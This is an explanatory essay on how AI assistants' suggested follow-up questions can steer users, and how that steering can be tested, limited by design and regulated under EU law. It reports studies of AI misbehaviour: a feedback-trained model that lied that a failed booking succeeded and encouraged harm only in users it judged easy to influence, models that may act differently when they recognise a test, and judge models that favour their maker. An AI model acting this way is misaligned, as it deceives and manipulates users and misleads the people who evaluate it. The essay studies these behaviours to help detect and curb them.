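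Later work found the same problem in language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, users wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, and they gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error. The model often learned to lie that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead talked users out of the trip with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?", which makes no false claim but serves to avoid a bad rating.

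In another task, only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Vulnerable people may be harder to identify in real conversations than they were from these descriptions. Still, the average result over all users could be good even if a few receive very bad suggestions, so a good test should also report results for groups that may be vulnerable, such as people with a new diagnosis.

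### Swap test

A workable test has four parts: a swap test, a coverage check, a holdout group and a follow-up over several weeks. Outsiders can run the first two on any public assistant, but they need volunteers or the company's help for the other two.

In a swap test, researchers write a conversation, change one detail and compare the suggestions. They might ask about one party's tax plan and then another's, or how to cancel a subscription from the assistant's maker and then one from a competitor. They can also keep the request the same and change the user's stated age, sex or religion. Because an assistant may suggest different questions each time, they have to run each version many times and compare those runs with each other to see how much the suggestions vary by chance.

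Suppose researchers run 100 conversations about each of two parties and collect 300 suggested questions for each. Half of the suggestions for each party are neutral. For the first party, 30 per cent are critical and 20 per cent favourable, compared with 15 per cent and 35 per cent for the second. A suggested question is therefore twice as likely to be critical when a user asks about the first party.

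This still doesn't prove favouritism, because more critical questions may be reasonable if, for example, the first party's leader is on trial for fraud. Haak and Schaer had a similar problem when they compared search suggestions for male and female politicians, who may also have held different offices. Testers can avoid much of this problem by inventing two parties and describing them in the same conversation, so that only the name and political direction differ. But the assistant may treat invented parties differently from real ones. Using both kinds would show whether the difference depends on facts about a real party.

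An assistant sometimes needs to suggest different medical questions to different users. A 30-year-old woman may need a question about pregnancy that a 75-year-old man doesn't. Experts who don't know which company made the assistant can judge whether such differences make sense.

Language models can do most of the labelling, but the choice of model affects the results. When Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used three models as judges for *DarkBench*, a collection of tests for manipulative design, Google's Gemini rated Gemini models as less biased towards Google's brand than the other two judges did. Testers should therefore use judges from several companies and have people check a sample of the labels.

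### Coverage check

A swap test can miss a fault that affects every version equally. If an assistant never suggests asking what a medicine protects against, replacing one drug with another will reveal no difference.

To find such gaps, researchers need a list of important questions before they look at the suggestions. For the blood pressure medicine, doctors and patients might list what it protects against, what to do about a missed dose, which medicines to avoid and when to seek urgent help. The researchers then run several hundred varied conversations and record how often the assistant suggests each question. They should also count a question as covered if the assistant has already answered it, because a good answer can make a suggestion unnecessary.

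An assistant that shows three suggestions at a time can't include every question at once, so researchers can follow each suggestion through several more replies to see whether a missing question appears later. Recursive algorithm interrogation does the same for search boxes. If the question never appears in 300 independent conversations, it probably appears in fewer than 1 per cent of all such conversations.

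Whoever writes the list has much influence over the result. Doctors may leave out the cost of a medicine, and patients may leave out a rare but serious interaction. Publishing the list in advance lets others object to it and prevents the testers from adding questions after they see which ones the assistant didn't suggest. But it also lets companies make their assistants suggest exactly those questions, so it would be wise to keep a second list private until after the test.

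### Holdout group

To test whether suggestions change what people ask, a company can withhold them from a randomly selected holdout group and compare that group's questions with those of other users. For follow-up offers, the company should remove the offer after the model has written its reply, because telling the model not to make offers could also change the rest of the answer.

One way to compare the groups is the total variation distance:

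$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of questions about topic *i* when users see no suggestions, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the share when they do. A distance of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means the two groups have no topics in common. The following shares are invented.

| Topic | Without suggestions | With suggestions | Difference in percentage points |
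|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 50% | 40% | 10 |
| What the medicine protects against | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| Alternatives to the medicine | 20% | 40% | 20 |

The differences add up to 40 percentage points, or 0.4, and half of that is 0.2. At least 20 of every 100 questions would therefore have to change topic to turn one set of shares into the other. The formula halves the sum because each question that changes topic counts twice, by lowering one topic's share and raising another's.

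For the two parties in the swap test, the same formula gives 0.15.

The distance between topic shares can understate steering because opposite changes cancel out. If suggestions move ten people from side effects to alternatives and ten others from alternatives to side effects, the shares stay the same. The distance also misses changes within a topic, such as from "How common are the side effects?" to "How bad can the side effects get?" Researchers should therefore measure the tone of the questions as well as their topics.

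Shares also don't show whether suggestions replaced other questions or added to them. Suppose the 100 users in the holdout group ask 50 questions about side effects, 30 about what the medicine protects against and 20 about alternatives, while 100 users with suggestions ask 50, 25 and 50. The shares with suggestions are again 40, 20 and 40 per cent, but questions about side effects haven't fallen, and those about what the medicine protects against have fallen by only five. Most of the change comes from the 30 extra questions about alternatives. Adding questions is a milder influence than displacing them, although it can still leave someone with a one-sided picture.

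Chance alone also produces some distance. With the shares in the left-hand column, two groups of 100 independent questions would differ by about 0.08 on average even if suggestions had no effect. With 10,000 questions in each group, the figure falls to about 0.008. Comparing two halves of the holdout group shows roughly how large this noise is, provided each user's questions all stay in the same half.

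The rate at which users accept suggestions can overstate or understate how much the suggestions steer them. Suppose 1,000 users see two suggestions and another 1,000 see none, and each user asks about a topic at most once.

| Suggestion | Users who click it | Users who see it but type the question themselves | Users who type the question without seeing it | Additional users who ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
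| "Can I drink alcohol while taking it?" | 300 | 20 | 240 | 80 |
| "What are the natural alternatives?" | 50 | 60 | 40 | 70 |

Take-up is 30 per cent for the suggested question about alcohol and 5 per cent for the one about alternatives, but the two suggestions lead nearly the same number of additional people to ask. Take-up greatly overstates the influence of the alcohol suggestion because most people who clicked on it would have asked the question anyway. It understates the influence of the suggestion about alternatives because some people read it and later typed their own version. The rate at which ChatGPT users followed proposals in the donated histories has the same weakness as a measure of influence, since Karnam and colleagues had no comparison group without proposals.

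A large distance could come from warnings about alcohol or from advertisements for supplements, so it isn't bad in itself. To tell these cases apart, researchers can show a sample of users the questions that became more common, explain how the assistant chose them, and ask whether the users would want such suggestions again.

### Follow-up over weeks

The effect of suggestions can grow as people learn from them, or it can fade, as it did in the 108-day search experiment. A holdout test that lasts a few days would miss either change.

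A longer test should ask people about their beliefs and plans before it begins, after a week and after two months. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studies how to warn people of hidden aims in a conversation, uses shifts in belief as an immediate measure of manipulation. It builds on research by Shen and colleagues, who found short-term changes after ordinary conversations with advisers that had hidden incentives. Measuring beliefs isn't enough, because someone may come to doubt a medicine and still take it. If participants consent, researchers could also ask them whether they have changed their treatment or spoken to a doctor.

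In the final week of the test, the company could turn off suggestions for everyone. If people who used to see them still type more questions about alternatives than the holdout group, the suggestions have changed what they ask unprompted. This comparison is the closest practical measure of whether the suggestions shifted people's preferences. The change could also reflect a useful skill or new information, so the researchers should again ask people whether they are glad of it.

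The analysis has to include people who stop using the assistant. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between changing users' interests and changing who the users are, and the two can look alike in the data. Suppose 30 of 100 patients are interested in alternative treatments, and 40 of the others leave because they are annoyed by a month of suggestions about those treatments. The interested share rises from 30 to 50 per cent, even though nobody has changed their mind.

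Longer use is also a poor sign that people benefited. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tests whether manipulative messages keep people chatting after they try to say goodbye, and whether people stay out of curiosity, guilt, anger or enjoyment. An angry user may write several more messages just to complain, and a company that counts messages would record them as engagement. A follow-up should therefore ask people why they continued.

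### What existing benchmarks measure

DarkBench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models. Its 660 prompts are designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including flattery, favouring the maker's own brand and changing the meaning of a text while summarising it. Kran and colleagues tested 14 models and found the behaviours in 48 per cent of conversations on average. Because the prompts were adversarial, this figure doesn't show how common the behaviours are in ordinary conversations.

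None of the six categories covers suggested questions. "User retention" sounds related, but it measures whether the model tries to create a sense of friendship, which occurred in 77 per cent of the relevant conversations. An assistant could pass that test by sounding businesslike while suggesting one question after another about supplements.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing for improper steering. It checks whether 26 models encourage unhealthy attachment or needlessly prolong conversations. The benchmark has 969 opening messages, taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations, and 3,147 checks of the replies. One category, "engagement hooks", includes cliffhangers, unfinished threads and withholding information that the model could give at once. This category would probably include "I can tell you three things most patients get wrong about this medicine".

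The benchmark would not catch the follow-up "What are the natural alternatives?", because the judge's instructions don't cover which topics a follow-up favours or leaves out. The researchers also selected casual and personal conversations and discarded purely factual questions, so the benchmark leaves out many of the requests that lead to useful or one-sided suggestions. Among the models tested, Grok 4.7 failed the fewest checks, 13.8 per cent, compared with 19.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 28.6 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. These scores combine nine kinds of behaviour, so they shouldn't be used to rank how well the models suggest questions.

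*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measures influence on people directly, through nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health, then discussed the topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden goal, and in one version it was also told to use manipulative techniques. A control group read information cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, participants rated the belief again and could make commitments, including one involving money.

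In experiments, Gemini 3 Pro changed both beliefs and behaviour, but using manipulative techniques more often did not consistently make it more successful. Counting questionable suggestions therefore can't replace a comparison with a holdout group, since one well-placed question might influence people more than ten clumsy ones. However, the experiments tested a model that argued for a position, and they didn't isolate the effect of the questions it proposed.

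An assistant's good results on another task are also weak evidence that its suggestions are harmless. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six settings, including negotiations and work with software tools, and ranked the models in each setting by how often they manipulated others. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order every time and 0 no relationship. With only six models, each correlation is imprecise, but an average this low gives no reason to skip a direct test of suggested questions, which none of these benchmarks provides.

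### Simulated users, recognisable tests and private data

Simulated users let researchers run thousands of conversations about dangerous subjects cheaply and without exposing anyone to harm. A swap test or coverage check needs only a script. But a language model playing a patient can't reveal what real patients would have asked unprompted. Its questions are predictions of what patients would ask, and they may resemble the assistant's own suggestions because both models were trained on similar text. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view, so a test without people can't measure that success.

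The EUDAIMONIA researchers made their tests harder to recognise by adapting real messages. Seven annotators saw pairs of messages, one real and one adapted, and tried to pick the real one. For the adaptations that the researchers kept, the annotators were right only 29 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the adapted messages seemed more natural than the real ones. A model may still notice signs of a test that people miss.

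A model that recognises a test could offer balanced suggestions during it and different ones elsewhere. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because training can teach a model to respond to small cues. The model that Williams and colleagues trained behaved well with most users and badly with those who seemed easy to influence, so a test that simulates only calm, independent users would miss the problem. Such manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than they had before their training.

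Companies may also train on test questions that have been published. Huang and colleagues released their opening messages in May 2026 but kept 229 longer conversations private. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, did best on both sets, so their scores don't seem to come only from familiarity with the public messages. But in the longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth place to eleventh and Claude Opus 4.6 from sixth to fourteenth, which is a good reason to test suggestions beyond the first reply.

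An assistant is less likely to recognize a test that uses holdout groups or long follow-ups, because the conversations are real. But companies control these tests, and a company that finds manipulation in its own product has little reason to publish the result. Carroll and colleagues observe in the 2023 paper that outside researchers seldom get permission to work inside companies to study the effects of recommender systems. Access to the underlying model isn't enough either, because companies add private instructions to their chatbots, which Kran and colleagues couldn't systematically test, and a separate system may write the clickable suggestions.

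Donated chat histories partly get around this. WildChat, the public collection behind EUDAIMONIA, is of little use for following people over time, because nearly 95 per cent of its users have only one conversation. The people who donated histories to Karnam and colleagues had used ChatGPT for an average of 714 days. Their files contain messages, replies and details such as the time and the model, so researchers can use them to study offers made in the text of the replies. Karnam and colleagues don't mention any record of clickable suggestions that users saw and ignored.

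If companies aren't required to share such data, researchers could create their own holdout group by giving volunteers a browser extension that records suggestions and hides them for a randomly chosen half. The extension wouldn't work in mobile apps, and people who agree to install it may be more wary of suggestions than most. With a few thousand volunteers, researchers could still detect a large change in what people ask, but probably not one confined to 2 per cent of users.

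## What rules and designs could limit steering

A company can limit steering when it trains the system that generates suggestions, filters the suggestions or decides how to show them. Regulators can require companies to explain, label or stop certain practices. Few researchers have tested these measures on suggested questions, so much of the evidence comes from related problems such as AI-assisted writing.

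### Off switches and sensitive subjects

The simplest constraint is a switch that hides every suggestion without changing the answers. Existing switches do less. TechRadar found that ChatGPT's setting for follow-up suggestions didn't stop the offers in the model's text. According to Google's *Find videos faster*, trending suggestions may still appear because they aren't personalised.

An effective setting for turning off suggestions would cover clickable lists, drafted messages and follow-up offers together. The offers are the hardest to turn off because the model writes them into its reply, so the company has to train or instruct it to leave them out. The setting should still allow clarifying questions that the answer depends on, such as which other medicines a patient takes.

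A switch that turns suggestions off has few drawbacks, but it mostly protects people who are already wary enough to look for it. Turning suggestions off by default would also protect everyone else, but they would miss useful questions such as the one about alcohol.

A company can also hold back suggestions only on sensitive subjects. ByteDance's system already does this in conversations it classifies as unsafe. Extending the rule to all of health or politics would take suggestions away from many people who don't know what to ask. A narrower rule for medicines would replace the questions a model generates with a short list, checked by doctors and pharmacists, on missed doses, interactions and when to seek help. The reviewers would then influence what people ask, as the model did before, but they could publish and defend their list.

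### Letting users think first

Another option is to delay help until users have formed their own thought. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Thinks First?* with 398 people, who wrote an essay about the four-day working week and then checked AI-written passages for errors. One group had a chatbot that would write text for them from the start. Another group had a chatbot that only guided them until their draft contained a position and a supporting claim, and then offered to write text.

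People in the second group spent longer writing and less time checking, and their total time did not measurably differ. To test whether the delay alone explained this, Su and colleagues gave another group the same delays regardless of what they had written. People who had earned access sent more prompts than this comparison group and finished checking faster, with similar accuracy at spotting errors. However, Su and colleagues recruited the comparison group later instead of assigning people to it at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

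The equivalent for suggested questions would be to show none until the user has typed a question. That should reduce displacement, since the user's original idea is already on the screen. It would not help people who open an assistant with a vague worry and don't know how to put it into words.

Stronger friction takes users more time and effort. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, with six deliberately awkward ones and with no AI. One awkward version required prompts of at least 20 words, and another blurred its reply unless the user held down four keys at once. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, all six increased workload, writing time and the feeling of owning the text. On average, all six also took longer than writing without AI.

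The version closest to a suggested question replied only with questions that challenged the user's premises. Participants took about 6.1 minutes with it, compared with 3.2 with the ordinary chatbot, and rated their ownership of the text at 4.25 out of 5, compared with 2. They later recalled more of what they had written, scoring 0.78 out of 1 instead of 0.38. But people who wrote without AI scored 0.88, so the questions may have helped mainly by leaving the writing to the participants. One participant who already knew what to argue wanted supporting facts and found the questions frustrating.

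Some people also got around the obstacles, including one who reached the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters. If a box asked "Are you sure you want to ask this?" before each suggested question, users would probably click through it without reading it. Chen and Gero measured effort, ownership and memory in tasks of 50 to 80 words, so their study can't show whether friction leads people to ask better questions.

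### A question that challenges the answer

Designers can also make the system vary the questions when it generates its list. Baidu's results suggest that this reduces clicks only slightly, but a varied list can still favor one view. A stronger rule would reserve one place in the list for a question that tests the answer the user has just read. After an answer that praises a blood pressure medicine, the question could be "How strong is the evidence that it prevents strokes?" After a list of side effects, it could be "How common are the serious ones?"

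*MetaCues* (Singh, Taneja and colleagues, 2026) is the best available test of a similar idea. In the study, 146 people each researched one of two topics with an AI search tool, and about half of them saw reflective cues beside the answers. The cues prompted them to look for overlooked perspectives, open the sources or ask a follow-up, without proposing a particular search. The researchers then measured how much each person's queries differed in meaning.

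| Topic | Spread of queries without cues | Spread of queries with cues |
|---|---|---|
| Music during school exams | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| A social media ban for under-16s | 0.23 | 0.26 |

Only the difference for music was statistically significant (*p* = 0.045), and it would not remain so after a standard correction for testing two topics. Participants knew less about music in exams than about social media, so the pattern fits other evidence that people are easier to influence on unfamiliar subjects. People who saw the cues did not open measurably more sources, even though one type of cue included a request to do so.

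Participants did become more confident in their opinions. Singh and colleagues see this as a possible sign of deeper engagement, but they did not test whether the confidence was justified. If it wasn't, a challenging question could do harm by giving people the impression that they had checked their opinions.

*Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that shows clinicians questions next to predictions about treatments for chronic back pain. One question is whether the prediction has changed the clinician's first judgement, and why. Six spine specialists generally thought the questions would not help them much, because the questions covered things they already consider or regard as minor. They thought the questions would be more useful as reminders at the end of a long day, or for beginners.

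Designers can still learn from the specialists' criticism. The specialists wanted questions that fit the case, raise something outside routine reasoning, lead to an action, arrive at the right time and don't demand too much. Putting the same question under every answer, such as "What are the arguments against this?", would fail most of these criteria. In *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, von Davier and Forlizzi (2026) reach a similar view from building tools for art interpretation and privacy. They report that questions specific to a field can support critical thinking, but may have to adapt to the user's expertise.

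None of this evidence shows that challenging questions improve decisions in open-ended chats, which Fischer and colleagues leave to future work. They also found that a language model sometimes generated questions about measurements, such as haemoglobin, that were missing from the patient data, so the questions need checking.

Suggested questions can also create false balance. If an assistant correctly answers that vaccines don't cause autism, suggesting "What is the evidence that they do?" invites more doubt than the evidence justifies. "How did researchers test this?" lets users challenge the answer just as well without implying that the opposite is likely. Companies should therefore write the rule in terms of evidence rather than opposing sides.

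### A reward without engagement

The constraints so far leave the training alone. If a company rewards clicks or longer conversations, the model will keep looking for suggestions that produce them within whatever limits remain. The company could instead reward a suggestion for the number of people it led to ask something they were glad to have asked:

$$V = E\,(g-s)$$

Here *E* is the number of extra people who ask because of the suggestion, which can be measured with a holdout group. Of the people who asked, *g* is the share who later say they are glad they did, and *s* is the share who say they wish they hadn't.

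In the invented example of 1,000 users, the suggestion about alcohol led 80 additional people to ask, and the one about natural alternatives led 70. Each suggestion could be scored by subtracting the number of these people who are sorry they asked from the number who are glad. If 90 per cent are glad they asked about alcohol and 5 per cent are sorry, that suggestion scores 68. If 35 per cent are glad they asked about alternatives and 50 per cent are sorry, that one scores −10.5. A reward for clicks would have favoured both, with 300 points for the first and 50 for the second.

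This reward is slow and expensive to measure because it requires surveys and a holdout group. A model trained on the surveys would have to score most suggestions, and the suggestion model could learn to exploit that scoring model, as ByteDance's did. Users may also be glad of a question only because earlier suggestions changed their minds. Alibaba's tests showed that removing clicks from the reward also discards information about what interests people.

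A rule against training question suggestions to maximize engagement has to cover launch decisions too, because a company could still select for engagement by launching whichever version gets the most clicks. Outsiders can't see the training reward or the launch decisions, so they would have to trust the company or send in an auditor.

### What the companies' own rules cover

Google has the most explicit rules, which it applies when filtering predictions. Besides banning hateful content and positions for or against a politician, it excludes claims about taking part in an election or about the election's integrity. It also excludes predictions that connect a named person with disparaging or sensitive terms, or that accuse people of serious malevolent acts without well-established evidence. If the software misses a prediction that breaks these rules, staff remove it and close variations of it.

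These rules are public, which makes them easier to criticise. But Google allows exceptions for educational, historical and artistic contexts, and for content that helps people understand current events. Since almost any suggestion about a politician concerns current events, an outsider often can't tell whether leaving one out follows the rules. The filters also work unevenly across languages and social groups. The policies apply to the content of individual predictions, so a list of harmless questions that all steer users toward the same view doesn't break them.

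OpenAI's main public rules are in its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. An earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) ruled out using the models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy, and listed selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints as ways to steer a user. A one-sided list of suggested questions fits that description well. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* added a commitment to optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

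The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises it around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The values imply a rule against improper steering but don't mention suggested questions. The update also removed much of the detailed style guidance, where a rule about offers at the end of a reply would naturally have fit.

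Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and are little help with hard cases. Suggested questions are a hard case, since "respect human agency" doesn't settle whether a model should offer a worried patient a question about alternatives.

Anthropic's constitution, which the company published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, asks Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, and not to foster reliance for its own sake. It limits Claude to legitimate means of influence, such as evidence and sound arguments, and treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation. It also asks Claude to volunteer information the user would want, so Claude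 should include a warning about alcohol in its answer rather than withhold it behind a teaser.

The constitution has no specific rule for suggested questions, but the disclosure test is easy to apply to them. An assistant could comfortably explain that it suggested the alcohol question because the combination can be dangerous, but not that it suggested supplements because its maker earns a commission.

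Both documents describe what companies want their models to do and are not evidence of what the models do. They also may not cover every model in a product. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models, and if a company uses a small separate model to write the suggested questions below each reply, principles for the main assistant may have no effect on that model's training.

### Removing a suggestion also steers

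Filters and silence on sensitive subjects share a difficulty. Taking a suggestion away changes what people ask, just as adding one does.

In 2020, for example, Engadget reported that Google's autocomplete would no longer complete either "You can vote by" or "you can't vote by" with "phone". One of those two statements is true for any given voter, so Google's election rule removes a true statement along with a false one. Android Central's *Google Search will no longer auto-complete certain election queries* quotes a statement from Google's policy director, David Graff, explaining that the company wants to be very careful about what it highlights in such a prominent place.

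That is a sound reason, because a false suggestion about voting can reach millions of people and cause some of them to lose their vote, while people who aren't shown a true suggestion can still search for the information if they know to ask. Deciding case by case would require Google to know the voting rules everywhere and apply them correctly in real time.

Applying the same removal rule to every candidate can also favor one of them. Suppose people search for three scandals involving one candidate and none involving the rival. A filter that removes every negative suggestion would help only the first candidate. Leaving the suggestions in place isn't neutral either, because the searches may come from a smear campaign, and showing the suggestions will prompt more of them. Google therefore makes a political choice whether it removes the suggestions or keeps them.

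Companies still have reason to filter suggestions, because a suggestion that falsely calls someone a criminal does harm that an omission rarely does. But filters need the same scrutiny as the suggestions they remove. Companies should first publish a reason for each category of removal, specific enough for outsiders to find mistakes. "Potentially hazardous medical claims" is a start, but readers would still need borderline examples to know whether the category includes "Can I stop taking this medicine?"

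A filter also needs its own audit, which has to count both the hazardous questions it misses and the harmless ones it removes. Suppose a system generates 1,000 questions about medicines, of which 50 are hazardous. The filter removes 45 of these, along with 95 of the 950 harmless ones. The company can truthfully report that it catches 90 per cent of hazardous questions. But 95 of the 140 questions it removed, or 68 per cent, were harmless, and some may have been the ones patients needed most. Auditors could also run a swap test on the removals, to see whether the filter blocks the same question more often about one party, religion or company than about another.

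Ordinary audits can't determine which suggestions a filter removed or why, as the dispute over "Crooked Hillary" showed. Auditors need the list of candidate suggestions before filtering, with the reason for each removal. Publishing that record in full would spread the slander the filter had stopped and teach spammers how to get past it. A company could instead publish totals by category and language, and show individual removals only to independent researchers.

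Telling users when suggestions have been removed can cast suspicion on the person they searched for. If "We have hidden some suggestions" appears beside a neighbour's name, readers may infer that there is something to hide. A standing notice that the search engine never suggests crimes next to private individuals' names would inform people without singling anyone out.

### What users want from moderation

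Users seem to accept that suggestions should be filtered and that the filtering needs to be explained. Jhaver's 2026 study, *Users’ Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions*, draws on interviews with 20 regular search engine users. They broadly agreed that companies should at least remove clearly inappropriate suggestions, such as those that lead to illegal content, and they expected more moderation from search engines than from social media.

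Participants found less clear-cut cases harder. They saw moderation as a compromise between reliable information and access to varied views, but struggled to say how to reach one. They held the companies mainly responsible, but recognised that lawmakers, websites and users also had some responsibility.

They were clearer about procedure. They wanted to know the sources behind a suggestion and, after reporting one, to hear what happened and why. All of them found the reporting tools hard to find. Google's current process falls short of what they wanted. Google tells users on its help page to hold a finger on a prediction to report it, and warns that it might not remove what they report. A company could send an explanation without removing everything that anyone reports, which would be unwise because a candidate's supporters could then get inconvenient questions deleted.

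Participants also often asked for personal controls, such as blocking, muting and word filters. These suit suggested questions better than a single on/off switch because people can remove some suggestions and keep the rest. For example, someone recovering from an eating disorder could block suggestions about calories without changing what anyone else sees. However, people can block only what they have noticed or can anticipate, and word filters don't help them notice when a list leaves something out.

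Twenty interviews can show what kinds of concern exist but not how common they are, and Jhaver asked about autocomplete, not assistants. The study also records only what people say they want, so it doesn't show whether they would use a word filter.

### The German autocomplete ruling

Courts have treated suggestions mainly as a threat to reputation. In May 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a case brought by a food supplement and cosmetics company and its founder. When people typed the founder's name, Google suggested adding the German words for "Scientology" and "fraud". The founder denied any connection with either.

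The lower courts in Cologne had dismissed the claim because they didn't think a suggestion asserted anything about the person. The Federal Court held that users take such a combination to mean there is a real connection, and that a false one can violate a person's rights. It also treated the suggestions as Google's own content, because Google's software produced them. It did not require Google to check every suggestion in advance, but held that Google becomes liable if it learns of a violation and fails to act. The court sent the case back to Cologne to apply that standard.

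The ruling suits cases where a false suggestion is about an identifiable person, and the remedy is to change the filter. The company has to do little until someone complains, so victims must first discover the suggestion themselves. A company that wants to avoid lawsuits may also remove true suggestions about people who complain loudly.

The reasoning should also apply to an assistant that suggests "Do you want to know about the fraud case against her?" when no such case exists, since the company's own system generated the question. The remedy would be less effective, because a search engine can block one phrase, while a language model may generate the same question in other words in the next conversation. The ruling also does not help the patient with the one-sided list, because the list contains no false claims about anyone.

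### Manipulation and advertising under EU law

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, in force since February 2025, prohibits some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

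A suggestion engine that learned to lead frightened patients away from their medicine and towards supplements might meet all of these conditions. The distortion can be the system's aim or its effect, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove that the company wanted patients to stop treatment. It would still have to show that the technique was manipulative, which is difficult when every suggested question is innocuous and every answer is accurate. Most steering also does too little harm to any one person to meet the conditions.

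Article 5 separately bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. A recent diagnosis doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, though it may leave someone just as easy to influence. The article is therefore mainly a safeguard against extreme cases and will rarely apply to ordinary lists of suggested questions.

The EU's e-commerce directive requires commercial communications to be identifiable as such, along with the person or company behind them. Labeling a suggested question only as "sponsored" may therefore disclose too little. A better label names the advertiser and stays visible above the answer, because the sponsored question still determines the answer's subject.

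A label shown with a suggested question is easy to add but may not change much, just as warning people about a biased writing assistant did not stop it from shifting their opinions. It is also unclear whether to label a question as an advertisement when no advertiser pays for it but the company trains its suggestions on sales commissions, even though the effect on the patient is the same.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

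The most useful EU law for limiting steering is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which puts extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Google Search has had these duties since 2023. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first generative AI service to come under these rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, and EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* puts the maximum fine at 6 per cent of annual global turnover.

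It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its audience, and that many conversations involve no web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and doesn't appear to have separated its functions. A suggested question that starts a web search fits the designation easily. An offer at the end of an ordinary chat may not, unless chat counts as a system related to the search service, which Vermeulen and Lemoine think is arguable.

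The DSA's separate duties fit suggested questions to different degrees:

| Duty | Where a suggested question fits | Where it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the main parameters of recommender systems (Article 27) | A system that selects questions for a user resembles a recommender | The article addresses online platforms, not search engines |
| Offer a version of each recommender without profiling (Article 38) | The article names very large search engines, so it could cover questions chosen from a user's history | The DSA defines recommenders as systems that online platforms use |
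| Avoid manipulative interface design (Article 25) | A misleading button or a draft that is hard to reject | Again, the article addresses only online platforms |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) | One-sided questions about health or elections, shown to millions | A bad list that few people see |
| Keep a public archive of advertisements (Article 39) | A question that an advertiser has paid for | A question favoured because of sales commissions |

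The duty to assess systemic risks is the most promising, because it covers the design of algorithms and their effects on elections, minors and well-being. It could in principle cover a set of suggested questions that leans one way, even if nothing in them is false. OpenAI could respond by changing its training, its filter or its interface. But the company writes the first assessment of its own risks, and could leave out suggested questions unless the Commission or the independent auditors ask about them.

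Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe weeks before the designation. If it also sells suggested questions, researchers could use the archive of advertisements to look up which ones advertisers paid for.

Article 40 also gives researchers a right to data. Any qualifying researcher, including those at non-profit organisations, can use data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface. Public data helps little with studying suggested questions, because they appear in private conversations. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data if they need it to study systemic risks or a company's response to them. AlgorithmWatch is using this route to study whether Google's AI-written summaries take visitors away from news sites.

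Under Article 40, vetted researchers could ask OpenAI for the suggestions it generated, the ones it removed and why, and the results of any test in which it withheld suggestions from some users. But they can only get records that exist. If a company has never run such a test or logged its removals, the Commission would have to press the company to do so as part of its duty to reduce risks.
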